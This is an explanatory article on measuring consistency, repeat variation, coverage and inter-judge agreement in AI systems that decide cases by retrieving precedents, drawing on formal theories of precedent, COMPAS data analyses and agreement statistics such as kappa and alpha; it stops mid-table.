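# Measuring consistency, coverage and disagreement in AI judgments based on precedent

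## What a precedent-grounded judgment is and what can be measured

A precedent-grounded judgment is a decision on a new case that is based on the decisions in similar earlier cases. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries work this way, and so do some AI systems. In these systems, before a language model decides whether to remove a comment or pay a refund, software looks up past decisions on similar cases and adds them to the model's input. The aim is for similar cases to get similar verdicts. Researchers test such systems in several ways that measure different things, although people often call all of the results "consistency" or "reliability".

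In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a refund request to judge. A customer bought a co-operative survival game on Steam, an online game store, nine days ago and has played it for three hours. After the purchase, an update removed the online co-op mode that the store page advertised. The policy, in the researchers' paraphrase, promises a refund for any reason within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play. The customer is within the 14 days but has played an hour over the limit. Requests outside the limits can still go to review, but a refund is not guaranteed.

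The *target case* is the request to be decided. A *precedent* is a past case, consisting of its facts and recorded outcome, that helps to decide a new one. The *case base* is the full set of cases from which precedents come. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) divides precedent-grounded judgment into three steps: retrieval, selection and verdict.

Retrieval finds past cases similar to the target. An embedding model turns the text of each case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software fetches the past cases whose lists are closest to the target's. The number of cases it fetches is the *retrieval window*, written k. Suppose that k is 3 and the search returns the past cases that Yao and colleagues wrote for this request. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, one had a cheating ban on the game, and one had bought the game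 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. All three complained about the missing co-op mode, and each record ends in a denial.

In the selection step, a person or a model decides which of these cases bear on the target. The ban case looks easy to set aside, since the policy strips banned accounts of the right to a refund and our customer isn't banned. The currency case falls under a separate exclusion for in-game purchases. The case of the customer with 120 hours of play is harder, because it differs from the target only in degree.

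The selected precedents then determine the verdict. In Chen and Zhang's procedure, the verdict is the most common outcome among them, and in a tie the case nearest to the target decides. If the decider selects the 120-hour case, the customer gets no refund. The customer also gets no refund if the decider selects nothing, because the procedure treats an empty selection as a tie among all the retrieved cases and follows the nearest one, even though the decider has just rejected it. A more cautious design would report that no precedent applies and pass the request to a person.

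Selected precedents in this procedure are *binding*, meaning that their outcomes determine the verdict. Yao and colleagues studied non-binding precedents, which can inform the verdict but do not determine it. In their setup, the model reads the policy, the request and the three past cases together and answers in one step, under an instruction to apply the written criteria. The verdict depends on binding precedents by construction, but a test is needed to find out whether non-binding ones had any effect.

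### Why cases as well as rules

People need precedents only when the policy doesn't settle the matter. The Steam rule on review gives no test for who should get a refund, and two careful employees could read it differently.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) traces such gaps to both how rules are written and how they are applied. Drafters sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose, because a broad standard adapts better to situations nobody foresaw. But even a well-drafted rule needs interpreting to apply it to a particular case. A model given the rule "minimize harm" might count only physical injury, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and it might switch between the two unpredictably. Courts have several remedies for this, including *stare decisis*, the practice of standing by earlier rulings, which narrows the readings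 open to the next judge.

Chen and Zhang add a problem particular to online communities, where moderators often enforce unwritten norms that drift as members come and go. A past decision at least records how moderators applied a norm on a given day. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes collecting judged cases to complement high-level rules.

Many rulebooks already contain some cases. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, paired guidelines with examples of compliant and non-compliant responses. Such examples are the same for every target case. Retrieval selects new examples for each target, which is more useful when it works but adds another possible source of error.

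Applying precedents also requires interpretation. The judge has to decide which past cases are relevantly the same, instead of what a rule means.

### Following, distinguishing and binding force

No two cases are identical, so lawyers ask whether two cases are the same in all *relevant* respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example. A trustee wrongly hands trust property to someone who pays nothing for it, and a court orders the recipient to return it. In a later case, the recipient also pays nothing, but uses the property as security for a loan before learning of the breach of trust. The second court can follow the precedent and order the property's return, or it can *distinguish* the precedent, that is, decline to follow it because a relevant fact differs, and let the recipient keep the property.

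Distinguishing has limits, because otherwise precedents would have no force. The new ruling must leave the earlier result intact, and the court may not rely on a fact that was already present in the earlier case, since that would imply that the earlier court was wrong. In the Steam request, a decider cannot distinguish the 120-hour denial by pointing to the missing co-op mode, because the customer in that case made the same complaint. The decider can legitimately point to the nine days and the three hours of play.

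A precedent can also be read more or less broadly. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer was liable. That ruling could apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any product that can injure someone if negligently made. The 120-hour denial may likewise mean that losing a co-op mode never earns a refund, or only that 120 hours is too much play. The recorded outcome is the same under both readings, and distance between embeddings does not settle which is right.

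*Binding force* is the least intuitive part. People usually treat their own past decisions as evidence, and drop one if it now seems mistaken. A court bound by precedent must treat the earlier decision as correct even when it disagrees, unless it has the power to overrule that decision. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which compares the work of judges with the alignment of AI systems, treats this as central to what makes precedent special. Like such a court, an AI system with binding precedents gains predictability, but it repeats any mistake in the case base for as long as the mistaken case continues to pass selection.

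### Six properties that are easy to confuse

Three of the properties worth measuring come from older work on human coders, people who sort texts into categories. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff defines stability as whether one coder gets the same result when repeating the same work. Replicability, his term for agreement between judges, is whether coders who work independently from the same instructions get the same results. Accuracy is whether the results match a trusted standard. He ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence and stability as the weakest, but notes that a trusted standard is rarely available, so agreement is the usual choice.

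Precedents bring in three more:

- *Consistency* is the absence of conflict between verdicts on cases whose relevant facts call for the same outcome. Stability concerns one case run twice; consistency concerns two different cases.
- Dependence on the precedents means that the verdict would change if the precedents did, with the target case held fixed.
- *Coverage* is the share of possible or expected target cases that the case base can decide.

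An invented example shows how much these can differ. Adams and Novak each played a game for three hours before an update removed a mode they had paid for. Baker and Ortiz each played for 40 hours and lost interest. Suppose the right answer is to approve Adams and Novak and deny Baker and Ortiz, and that every search of the case base returns as many approvals as denials. Four crude systems would score as follows, on average.

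| Invented system | Right answers | Same verdict on a rerun | Like pairs decided alike | Depends on precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everyone | 50% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Approves surnames from A to M, denies the rest | 50% | 100% | 0% | No |
| Gives the right answer three times in four, at random | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% | No |
| Copies the outcome of one retrieved precedent, drawn at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |

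The system that denies everyone is perfectly stable and consistent, and would remain so if we deleted the policy and the case base. The most accurate of the four systems gives Adams and Novak different answers more than a third of the time. The only system that uses precedents is no more accurate than a coin flip.

Agreement can mislead in the same way. A judge that treats the two-hour limit as absolute would deny all four requests. It would agree completely with the system that denies everyone, though for a different reason, and both would be wrong about Adams and Novak.

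Good test designs allow for this. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measure whether a model gives the same verdict when its instructions are reworded. They acknowledge that a judge wrong on every item in the same way would get a perfect score, and they treat correctness as a separate question. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) pair a test that rewords a safety policy without changing its meaning, which should leave the verdicts the same, with one that makes the policy stricter or more lenient, which should change them. A judge that ignores the policy trivially passes the first test but fails the second. Tests of precedents need the same pairing, because a system that never changes its verdict may not be using the precedents.

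The properties partly depend on each other. A system that is right on every run is also stable, and judges who waver at random cannot agree reliably with each other. Accuracy and binding force can also conflict by design. A system that follows a wrongly decided binding precedent applies the doctrine of precedent correctly, but its answer is marked wrong against the reference answer. A low accuracy score alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a poor decider from a faithful decider with a poor case base.

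Coverage is a property of the case base, not of any single verdict. If the case base held only denials of customers who had lost interest after long play, it would be enough to decide Baker and Ortiz but would contain no precedent for Adams and Novak. A language model would probably answer all four anyway, but coverage would still be one half because it doesn't depend on the model's readiness to answer.

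### Repeat variation, the baseline for everything else

*Repeat variation* is how often a system changes its verdict when the same input is run again. Some of it is deliberate, because language models usually choose each next word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that some verdicts still changed between runs at temperature zero with the model version fixed, especially on close calls.

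Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the likely mechanism. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which it adds. Other users' traffic can therefore slightly change the numbers behind a refund decision, which may change the decision if "approve" and "deny" are nearly tied.

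This matters because precedents can affect those near-ties the most. Yao and colleagues call a request *borderline* if the model, deciding without precedents, approves it on some tries and denies it on others. Suppose a model approves such a request half the time and ignores precedents. An experimenter runs the request once with precedents recorded as denials and once with the same precedents recorded as approvals. The two verdicts will differ in half of all such experiments. In a quarter of all such experiments, the model will deny the request when the precedents are denials and approve it when they are approvals, which makes the precedents look decisive.

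So any claimed effect of a precedent has to exceed what happens when nothing changes. Weng and colleagues use a simple subtraction, which they call the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after an edit − share that change on identical reruns

If swapping the precedents changes 18 verdicts in 100, and rerunning the same input changes 12, the swap accounts for 6 points.

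This subtraction can miss a real effect, though. Let p be the chance of approval before the swap and q the chance after it. One run from each side will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and two runs of the original input will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is one half, both expressions equal one half for any value of q. The precedents could therefore raise a request's chance of approval from one half to one, and the excess flip rate would still be zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own setting, where a judge that already disagrees with itself looks more robust than it is because its agreement has little room to fall. They report scores for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time, but decline to interpret them.

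For borderline cases, it is better to run each version several times and compare approval rates. A change from a 50% chance of approval to certain approval then shows up as a rise of 50 percentage points. Two runs per version are too few, because a request with a 50% chance of approval gets the same verdict twice half the time and so looks settled. With six runs, the number Yao and colleagues used for the Steam request, all the verdicts match only once in 32 attempts. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

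## Formal tests of whether a set of precedents is consistent

If decisions in a case base conflict, a system that follows them faithfully will treat like cases differently, depending on which precedents the search returns. It therefore makes sense to check the case base before testing the model. Researchers in AI and law have a precise way to do this, based on *a fortiori* reasoning, which holds that a court that accepted a weak claim should also accept a stronger one.

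The philosopher John Horty built the *result model*, a formal theory of precedent, on this idea in 2011 and later extended it to facts that come in degrees. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) added definitions of complete case bases and landmark cases, and applied the theory to real records.

### When a precedent forces an outcome

A *dimension* is a way in which cases vary, together with an order that determines which values favour which outcome. In the Steam refund request, hours of play and days since purchase are dimensions, and more hours of play favour denial. A fact situation has one value on each dimension, and a case is a fact situation with an outcome, 0 or 1.

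The *strength order* compares fact situations. One is at least as strong as another for a given outcome if it is at least as strong on every dimension. This leads to the central definition, in which C is a case base, F and G are fact situations, and s is an outcome:

A set of precedents C forces outcome s for a new case with facts F if and only if C contains a precedent with facts G and outcome s, where F is at least as strong as G for s on every dimension.

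The past denial of the customer with 200 days and 120 hours therefore requires a denial for anyone with the same complaint who has owned the game for at least 200 days and played it for at least 120 hours. It does not determine the outcome for the customer with nine days and three hours, although Chen and Zhang's procedure would copy the denial once a decider selected that precedent. It also does not determine the outcome for a customer with ten days and 500 hours, whose claim is stronger on days owned but weaker on hours played. The model has no rule for weighing days against hours, so a decider can still distinguish the precedent.

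Three definitions follow:

- A case is *inconsistent* if the case base forces the opposite outcome for its facts. A case base is *consistent* if it contains no such case. Equivalently, there is no possible fact situation for which it forces both outcomes.
- A case base is *complete* if it forces an outcome for every possible fact situation.
- A case is a *landmark* if the rest of the case base does not force its outcome.

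Whatever a case base forces, one of its landmarks forces too. Deleting all the other cases would leave every forced outcome as it was.

### Six cases worked by hand

Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate these definitions with six people, each rated at low or high risk of reoffending. Being younger and having more prior offences both favour a high-risk rating.

| Case | Age | Prior offences | Rating | Consistent? | Landmark? |
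|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | Low | Yes | Yes |
| B | 35 | 5 | Low | No | Yes |
| C | 45 | 4 | Low | Yes | No |
| D | 30 | 2 | High | Yes | Yes |
| E | 35 | 7 | High | Yes | No |
| F | 40 | 3 | High | No | Yes |

Cases B and F conflict. The person in F is 40, has three prior offences and got a high-risk rating. The person in B is five years younger and has two more prior offences, so F forces a high-risk rating for B, but B got a low-risk one. B also forces a low-risk rating for F, because the person in F is older and has fewer prior offences. A conflict always involves at least one high-risk case and one low-risk case, and the test cannot show which of the two ratings was the mistake.

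The other four cases are consistent. A has fewer prior offences than anyone rated high-risk, and C is older than anyone rated high-risk, so no high-risk precedent forces a high-risk rating for A or C. E has more prior offences than anyone rated low-risk, and D is younger than B and C and has more prior offences than A, so no low-risk precedent forces a low-risk rating for D or E.

The *consistency percentage* is the share of cases without such a conflict:

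consistency percentage = 100 × (1 − (low-risk cases forced high + high-risk cases forced low) ÷ all cases)

Here that is 100 × (1 − (1 + 1) ÷ 6), or about 67%.

Now suppose that a 45-year-old with seven prior offences comes up for a rating. Only a high-risk precedent aged 45 or over could force a high rating, and the oldest is 40. Only a low-risk precedent with at least seven prior offences could force a low one, and the most that any of them has is five. The case base leaves this person open, so it is incomplete. In fact, no finite case base can be complete for these two dimensions. Someone a year older than the oldest high-risk precedent, with one more prior offence than any low-risk precedent, will always escape. (How much such gaps matter depends on which cases are likely to arise, a question for the section on coverage.)

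For a 37-year-old with four prior offences, F forces a high rating and B forces a low one. The same conflict arises for anyone aged 35 to 40 with three to five prior offences.

A weakness of the consistency percentage is that it depends on how many uncontroversial cases are on file, as well as on how much the precedents disagree. Two organisations with identical landmarks could therefore report quite different percentages. In the example, C and E are not landmarks, so we could delete them without changing anything that the case base forces. But the percentage would fall from 67% to 50%, because two of the four remaining cases conflict.

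### When the reason is on record too

The result model uses only facts and outcomes. Horty's *reason model* also uses the reasons that courts give. It represents a case by its *factors* (yes-or-no facts that each favour one side), its outcome, and the factors that the court gave as its reason.

In a trade secrets example from *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. In the defendant's favor, the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The court finds for the plaintiff because of the deception.

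Suppose a new plaintiff was also deceived and the information was again obtainable elsewhere, but this plaintiff took no security measures. Under the result model, the precedent does not constrain the outcome, because the new claim lacks a factor that the old one had. Under the reason model, the court has already held that deception alone outweighs the defendant's two factors together. It must therefore outweigh one of them, so the new plaintiff has to win.

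A stated reason can make a precedent apply to more cases. It also settles part of the question of how broadly to read a ruling, which came up in the case of the snail in the ginger beer. Liu and colleagues point out that the result model is a special case of the reason model in which the reason consists of every factor that favours the winner. An AI system's case base often contains only facts and outcomes. When it does, the result model is the one to use.

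### Reoffending records

COMPAS is a commercial program that authorities across the United States have used to score people's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of people whom the program had scored in Broward County, Florida, including whether they reoffended within two years. Van Woerkom and colleagues set the program's scores aside at first and treated each person as a case. The facts of the case were the person's age, sex, severity of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and number of prior offences, and the outcome was whether the person reoffended. The researchers took the direction of each dimension from a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each dimension a positive or negative weight.

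Of the 5,873 records, 473 (8.1%) were consistent. Two of the 88 landmarks together contradict about three quarters of the 5,400 inconsistent records. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences, a felony charge and 70 days in jail, who did not reoffend. In the result model, his record forces the prediction "will not reoffend" for anyone at least as old, with no more prior offences and no worse a record on the other dimensions. That group includes 1,765 people who did reoffend. The other was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences, a misdemeanour charge and no days in jail, who reoffended. Her record forces the opposite prediction for nearly 2,300 people who did not reoffend. Deleting these two records would not necessarily resolve all the inconsistencies, since other landmarks can contradict the same people.

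The researchers then kept only age and prior offences, which left 1,342 distinct records, and relabelled them with a simple rule. Other researchers had derived this rule from the COMPAS data using the CORELS algorithm. It predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Removing duplicates left 907 cases, which were fully consistent and had six landmarks.

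The table below adds two datasets whose outcomes also come from explicit rules.

| Dataset | Source of the outcome | Cases | Landmarks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, six features | What the person later did | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, age and prior offences only | What the person later did | 1,342 | 12 | 4.2% |
| The two-feature version, relabelled | The CORELS rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |
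| Dutch tort law | A formal version of the law | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | The benefit's eligibility rule | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |

Van Woerkom and colleagues explain the contrast between the COMPAS rows by the difference between reoffending, which is an event, and a risk assessment, which is a judgment. If an older woman with no criminal record commits a crime, it does not follow that anyone else will. But it is reasonable to expect whoever rates one person as high risk to give the same rating to someone younger with more prior offences.

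The drop from 1,342 records to 907 supports this explanation. The rule gives everyone with the same age and number of prior offences the same label, so each of the 435 records that disappeared must have had a counterpart with identical facts and the opposite outcome. Together, these pairs account for 870 contradictory records. No ordering of the dimensions could have raised consistency above about 35%.

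The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule never lowers anyone's risk for being younger or having more prior offences, and any such rule produces a consistent case base. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that, for yes-or-no factors, a case base is consistent exactly when some decision rule of this kind fits all of its cases. The relabelled data therefore confirm that the test passes a consistent decider, but they don't show how consistent human assessors would be.

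Van Woerkom and colleagues also describe the percentage as a measure of how well a straight line could separate the two outcomes, which seems too strict. No straight line fits the CORELS labels. To rate a 20-year-old with no prior offences as high risk and a 21-year-old with one as low risk, a line has to give a year of age more weight than a prior offence. But to rate a 68-year-old with four prior offences as high risk and a 24-year-old with three as low risk, it has to give a prior offence more weight than 44 years of age. The labels are still consistent, because the model requires each dimension to push in one direction but not at a constant rate.

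In practice, a case base needs to record what the decider decided. A refund team that instead stored "customer turned out to be honest" as the outcome would be recording an event, and should expect its precedents to conflict.

### Risk scores and missing features

In *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) found that COMPAS scores looked highly inconsistent, even though the scores are judgments of a sort and so should be more consistent. They argued that this was because the data lacked important input features. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), gives the full analysis.

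Scores can take more than two values, so the thesis uses an extended version of the result model in which a precedent sets a minimum or maximum score for other cases. If one person scores 7, anyone whose inputs each favor high risk at least as strongly should score at least 7. The raw scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court were all 0% consistent.

This is surprising because the developer has described the risk scales as regression models, and van Woerkom proves in the same thesis that a large family of these, the generalized linear models, always produces consistent case bases. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score with a function that only moves in one direction. If one person is at least as strong as another on every input, each term in the sum is at least as large, so the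 score is at least as high. Conflicts are therefore impossible, provided that the analyst has all the inputs and knows the direction of each one.

At least one step in that chain must therefore be wrong. The program might depend on age in a more complicated way, as Cynthia Rudin and colleagues have argued, or the analyst might have got a direction wrong, which van Woerkom considers unlikely because most of the inputs concern criminal history. He concludes that missing inputs are the most likely cause. The general score reportedly uses a measure of drug problems that the dataset lacks. If two people have the same recorded inputs but drug scores of 8 and 4, their different risk scores look like a conflict only because the drug scores are missing.

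A figure of 0% is also less serious than it sounds, because a single reversal of any size makes a record inconsistent. Raw scores have decimals, so reversals can be tiny, and a file of about 12,000 people gives many chances for one to occur.

The thesis then examines the supervision level, from 1 to 4, that COMPAS recommends. The inputs are the program's own three risk scores, so missing features are much less of a concern. The recommendations were 81% consistent when the inputs were raw scores and 100% consistent when they were decile scores, which place each person in one of ten bands relative to a comparison group.

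That increase should have been impossible, because Van Woerkom proves that grouping inputs into bands can never raise consistency. Coarser inputs make more pairs of people comparable, which creates more chances for conflict. The conversion from raw scores to deciles explains the increase. One person with a raw general score of 0.14 was in decile 7, while another with a lower raw score of 0.11 was in decile 8. The 2024 paper classed such cases as errors in the dataset. The thesis attributes them to the use of several comparison groups, and reconstructs at least three for the general score. Some of the groups were more than 99.5% male, which suggests separate groups for men and women. Studies that compare deciles across everyone in the file therefore mix different scales.

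Perhaps the best argument for the formal approach is that a result contradicting a theorem exposed a problem in a dataset that researchers had been using for years. The percentages alone were of little use in judging whether COMPAS is a fair or sensible program.

### Deciding when precedents conflict

Real case bases will usually contain some conflicts. Read literally, the theory requires every new decision to leave the case base consistent, so no decision is permissible if the case base is already inconsistent. In *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, Canavotto develops a suggestion of Horty's that avoids this problem by requiring only that a new decision add no new inconsistency.

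Canavotto's example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change where they pay income tax. Mr A had spent only one month in the new country but had a permanent job there. The court ruled against him because one month was too short. Mrs B had also spent one month in the new country, and she had a permanent job and a bank account there. The court ruled for her because of the job. These rulings conflict because they rank the short stay and the job in opposite orders.

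Mr C has spent one month abroad and has a permanent job there, but he also owns a house at home. A ruling in his favour would contradict Mr A's case, and Mrs B's case cannot justify it because she owned no house at home. A ruling for the home country would contradict Mrs B's case, but Mr A's case supports it. So Mr C must lose, even though the two precedents contradict each other.

The general test depends on whether precedents defeat or support a proposed decision. A precedent *defeats* the decision if it went the other way, its reason is also present in the new case, and the reason now proposed was present in the precedent. A precedent *supports* the decision if it went the same way, its reason is included in the proposed reason, and every opposing factor in the new case was also present in the precedent. Canavotto proves that a court may make any decision except one that some precedent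 defeats and none supports. At least one decision is always permissible, even if the case base is inconsistent.

The test also takes little computation, because looking for defeaters and supporters requires at most two comparisons per precedent. Checking the definition directly would mean going through every pair of opposing reasons, or about 67 million pairs for 26 factors.

When the test permits both outcomes, Canavotto suggests preferring the decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This seems reasonable for a small set of carefully chosen precedents, but risky for the logs that AI systems draw on. If a moderation team made the same questionable call 40 times in one afternoon, those calls would count as 40 separate authorities under a simple count.

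Courts also settle conflicts between precedents by looking at who decided each case and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalises the principle that the latest decision of the highest court prevails. Its procedure first discards precedents from courts with no authority over the present one and precedents that a later decision has overruled. It also discards decisions that the same court made *per incuriam*, that is, in ignorance of a binding precedent. It then takes the highest court's most recent decision from those that remain.

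A trade secret example in Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, shows why facts alone may not be enough:

| | Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Security measures | Reverse-engineerable product, disclosure to outsiders | Plaintiff |
| Case 2 | Security measures, deception | Reverse-engineerable product | Defendant |
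| Case 3 | Security measures, deception | Reverse-engineerable product, disclosure to outsiders | Undecided |

Case 3 is at least as strong for the plaintiff as Case 1 and at least as strong for the defendant as Case 2, so the precedents force both outcomes. If the same court decided Case 1 in March and Case 2 in June, and neither has lost its authority, the principle favours the defendant.

The principle gives a single answer as long as some binding precedent remains and no two of the highest court's decisions count as simultaneous. Di Florio and colleagues allow for ties because a court can hardly follow an unpublished ruling from the same week. Ties would be common in an online service, where hundreds of moderators may decide similar cases within an hour. But most services could store the time of each decision and the seniority of whoever made it, which would let them resolve many conflicts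 without reopening the cases.

### Choices that come before the test

Every figure so far depends on which dimensions someone chose and how they ordered the values on each. Van Woerkom and colleagues tried two statistical methods of setting these orders, using the same dataset about customers leaving a phone company. One method gave a consistency of 59.2% and the other 95.6%. Both methods learn the orders from the outcomes being tested, which may inflate the result. It would be safer for people who know the field to set the orders before anyone calculates a percentage.

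The result model also assumes that each dimension favours the same side regardless of the values of the others. The legal theorists Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor gave a counterexample in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but the two together are a reason to go.

The welfare benefit in the table has the same property. It pays pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital, but the hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient and beyond that distance if the spouse is an out-patient. Distance therefore favours approval in some cases and denial in others. A single fixed rule produced all 99,988 verdicts, yet consistency was 48.5% under one method and 71.1% under the other. It rose to 100% when the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex, and simplified the rule to match. A low percentage can therefore mean that the analyst has described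 the cases badly. Replacing distance and type of patient with a single yes-or-no feature for whether the distance qualifies would probably fix the description here.

Each added feature is one more respect in which a new case might be weaker than a precedent, so precedents force fewer outcomes and conflicts disappear. With enough features, no case forces the outcome of any other, every case is a landmark, and the case base is perfectly consistent but useless as a guide. It would help to report both the consistency percentage and the share of cases whose outcome is forced by another case.

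The result model also simplifies legal reasoning by going from facts to verdict in one step, while judges often settle intermediate questions first, such as whether the information was valuable. Hierarchical versions of the model add these steps. The AI and law researcher Trevor Bench-Capon objected that these versions ignore how strongly the facts establish an intermediate finding. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply to that criticism in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*.

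### Turning text into factors

The test can use age and prior offences directly because they are already numbers, but a person or program must first code text such as refund requests, moderation appeals and court opinions. Language models are the obvious candidates for this work.

The standard list of factors for trade secret disputes has 26 entries and comes from CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue from cases. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, used one language model to write passages of two to four sentences, each expressing a chosen factor. A second model labeled the passages, and a third settled disagreements. In a human check of 220 passages, with the models' labels hidden, the human and model labels matched on 217, an error rate of 1.4%.

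Real opinions are likely to be much harder to code. The researchers built each passage around one factor and kept it only if the models confirmed that factor. The wording also made the factors easy to identify, since a simple classifier based on words and word pairs could do so almost perfectly. Clean passages make sense for the study's main question, which was whether factors are detectable in a model's internal activity, but 1.4% is probably far too low as an estimate of coding errors in full-length opinions.

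One reason is that opinions mention many things that the court does not accept. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) studies a related task, detecting which statutory provisions French courts apply without citing them. Of 66 false alarms, 37 involved passages containing the language of a statute the court had not applied, often because the words came from a party's claim or a contract clause. Another 28 had the right area of law but the wrong rule. Human annotators had disagreed on 45 of the 66, so many of these passages were hard for people too. A model that codes factors could easily make the same mistake, for instance by recording "took security measures" when the plaintiff only alleged it.

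The approach based on courts and dates needs a different kind of coding, in which someone identifies the precedents that later courts overruled. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested language models on this with 236 examples. GPT-5, since superseded, scored 71% on an open-ended task of naming the overruled case, 75% on a second task and 100% on a third. Models sometimes named a case that the opinion only mentioned, found only one of several overruled cases, or invented a case. Newer models may well do better, but an error rate near 29% would leave many overruled precedents coded as still in force.

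If a model codes each of 26 factors correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 23% of cases will contain at least one mistake. A mistake can create a conflict or hide one. In the six-case example, misreading F's three prior offences as six would raise the consistency percentage from 67% to 100%.

Rechecking the landmarks could limit the damage from coding errors. Landmarks determine everything that the case base forces, and there are usually few of them. The COMPAS records contain 88 among 5,873 cases (1.5%), and a person could recheck their coding in a few days. A random sample of the remaining cases needs checking as well, because a coding error may have made a landmark look like an ordinary precedent.

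## Agreement between judges, and of a judge with itself

Even with a consistent case base, two judges can read the same precedents and reach different verdicts, and one judge can reach different verdicts on two occasions. The same statistics measure both kinds of disagreement. Researchers measure a judge's agreement with itself by treating each run as a separate judge.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

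*Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. Two judges who flipped coins would agree half the time, so researchers often add an *agreement coefficient*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For two judges the usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept its own overall approval rate but approved at random. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. A kappa of 0.5 means they disagree half as often as they would by chance.

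Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For Krippendorff's alpha, "chance" agreement is the agreement expected if all the judges' verdicts were pooled and dealt out at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to calculate alpha for any number of judges, for cases that some judges skipped, and for graded scores, where small disagreements count less than large ones. Alpha therefore suits a moderation team in which only a few moderators see each case. By convention, many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.667.

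### Why lopsided verdicts mislead

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an example that fits refund decisions well. Two judges each approve 95 of 100 cases, and they agree on 90:

| | B approves | B denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| A denies | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.90. By chance, both judges would approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the cases and both would deny 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Alpha is also about −0.05.

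Both figures are correct. A customer would get the same answer from either judge 90% of the time. But only kappa reflects that the judges agreed as little as their approval rates allow. Each denied five cases out of 100, and they never denied the same one, so they disagreed on ten, the most possible with five denials each.

Kappa's weakness here is that it depends on a handful of cases. If the judges had denied one case in common, kappa would be 0.16, and with three it would be 0.58. It also depends on the mix of verdicts. Two judges who both approve 45 cases, both deny 45 and split on ten have the same raw agreement of 0.90, but their kappa is 0.80. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect in data on 60 eyes. Two examiners agreed on 53, nearly always on "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data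 so that about half of those agreements were "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different coefficient, the B-statistic, which is less sensitive to imbalance and is 0.895 in their example. It seems like the wrong choice for refunds, because it hides that the judges never agreed on a denial. They also discuss an older suggestion, which is to report agreement separately for each verdict. The two judges gave 190 approvals and ten denials in total. The other judge agreed with 180 of the approvals (95%) and none of the denials. The most useful report gives raw agreement, a coefficient and the table of counts.

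### Agreement on precedents and agreement on verdicts

Judges can disagree about the verdict and about which retrieved cases to select as precedents. A study that measures only agreement on verdicts can miss much of this disagreement.

The three past cases in the Steam example were all denials, so under Chen and Zhang's binding procedure all judges would reach the same verdict, even if they disagreed about which cases were relevant. Such disagreement can affect the verdict only when the retrieved cases have mixed outcomes.

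| Agreement on precedents | Agreement on verdicts | Likely explanation |
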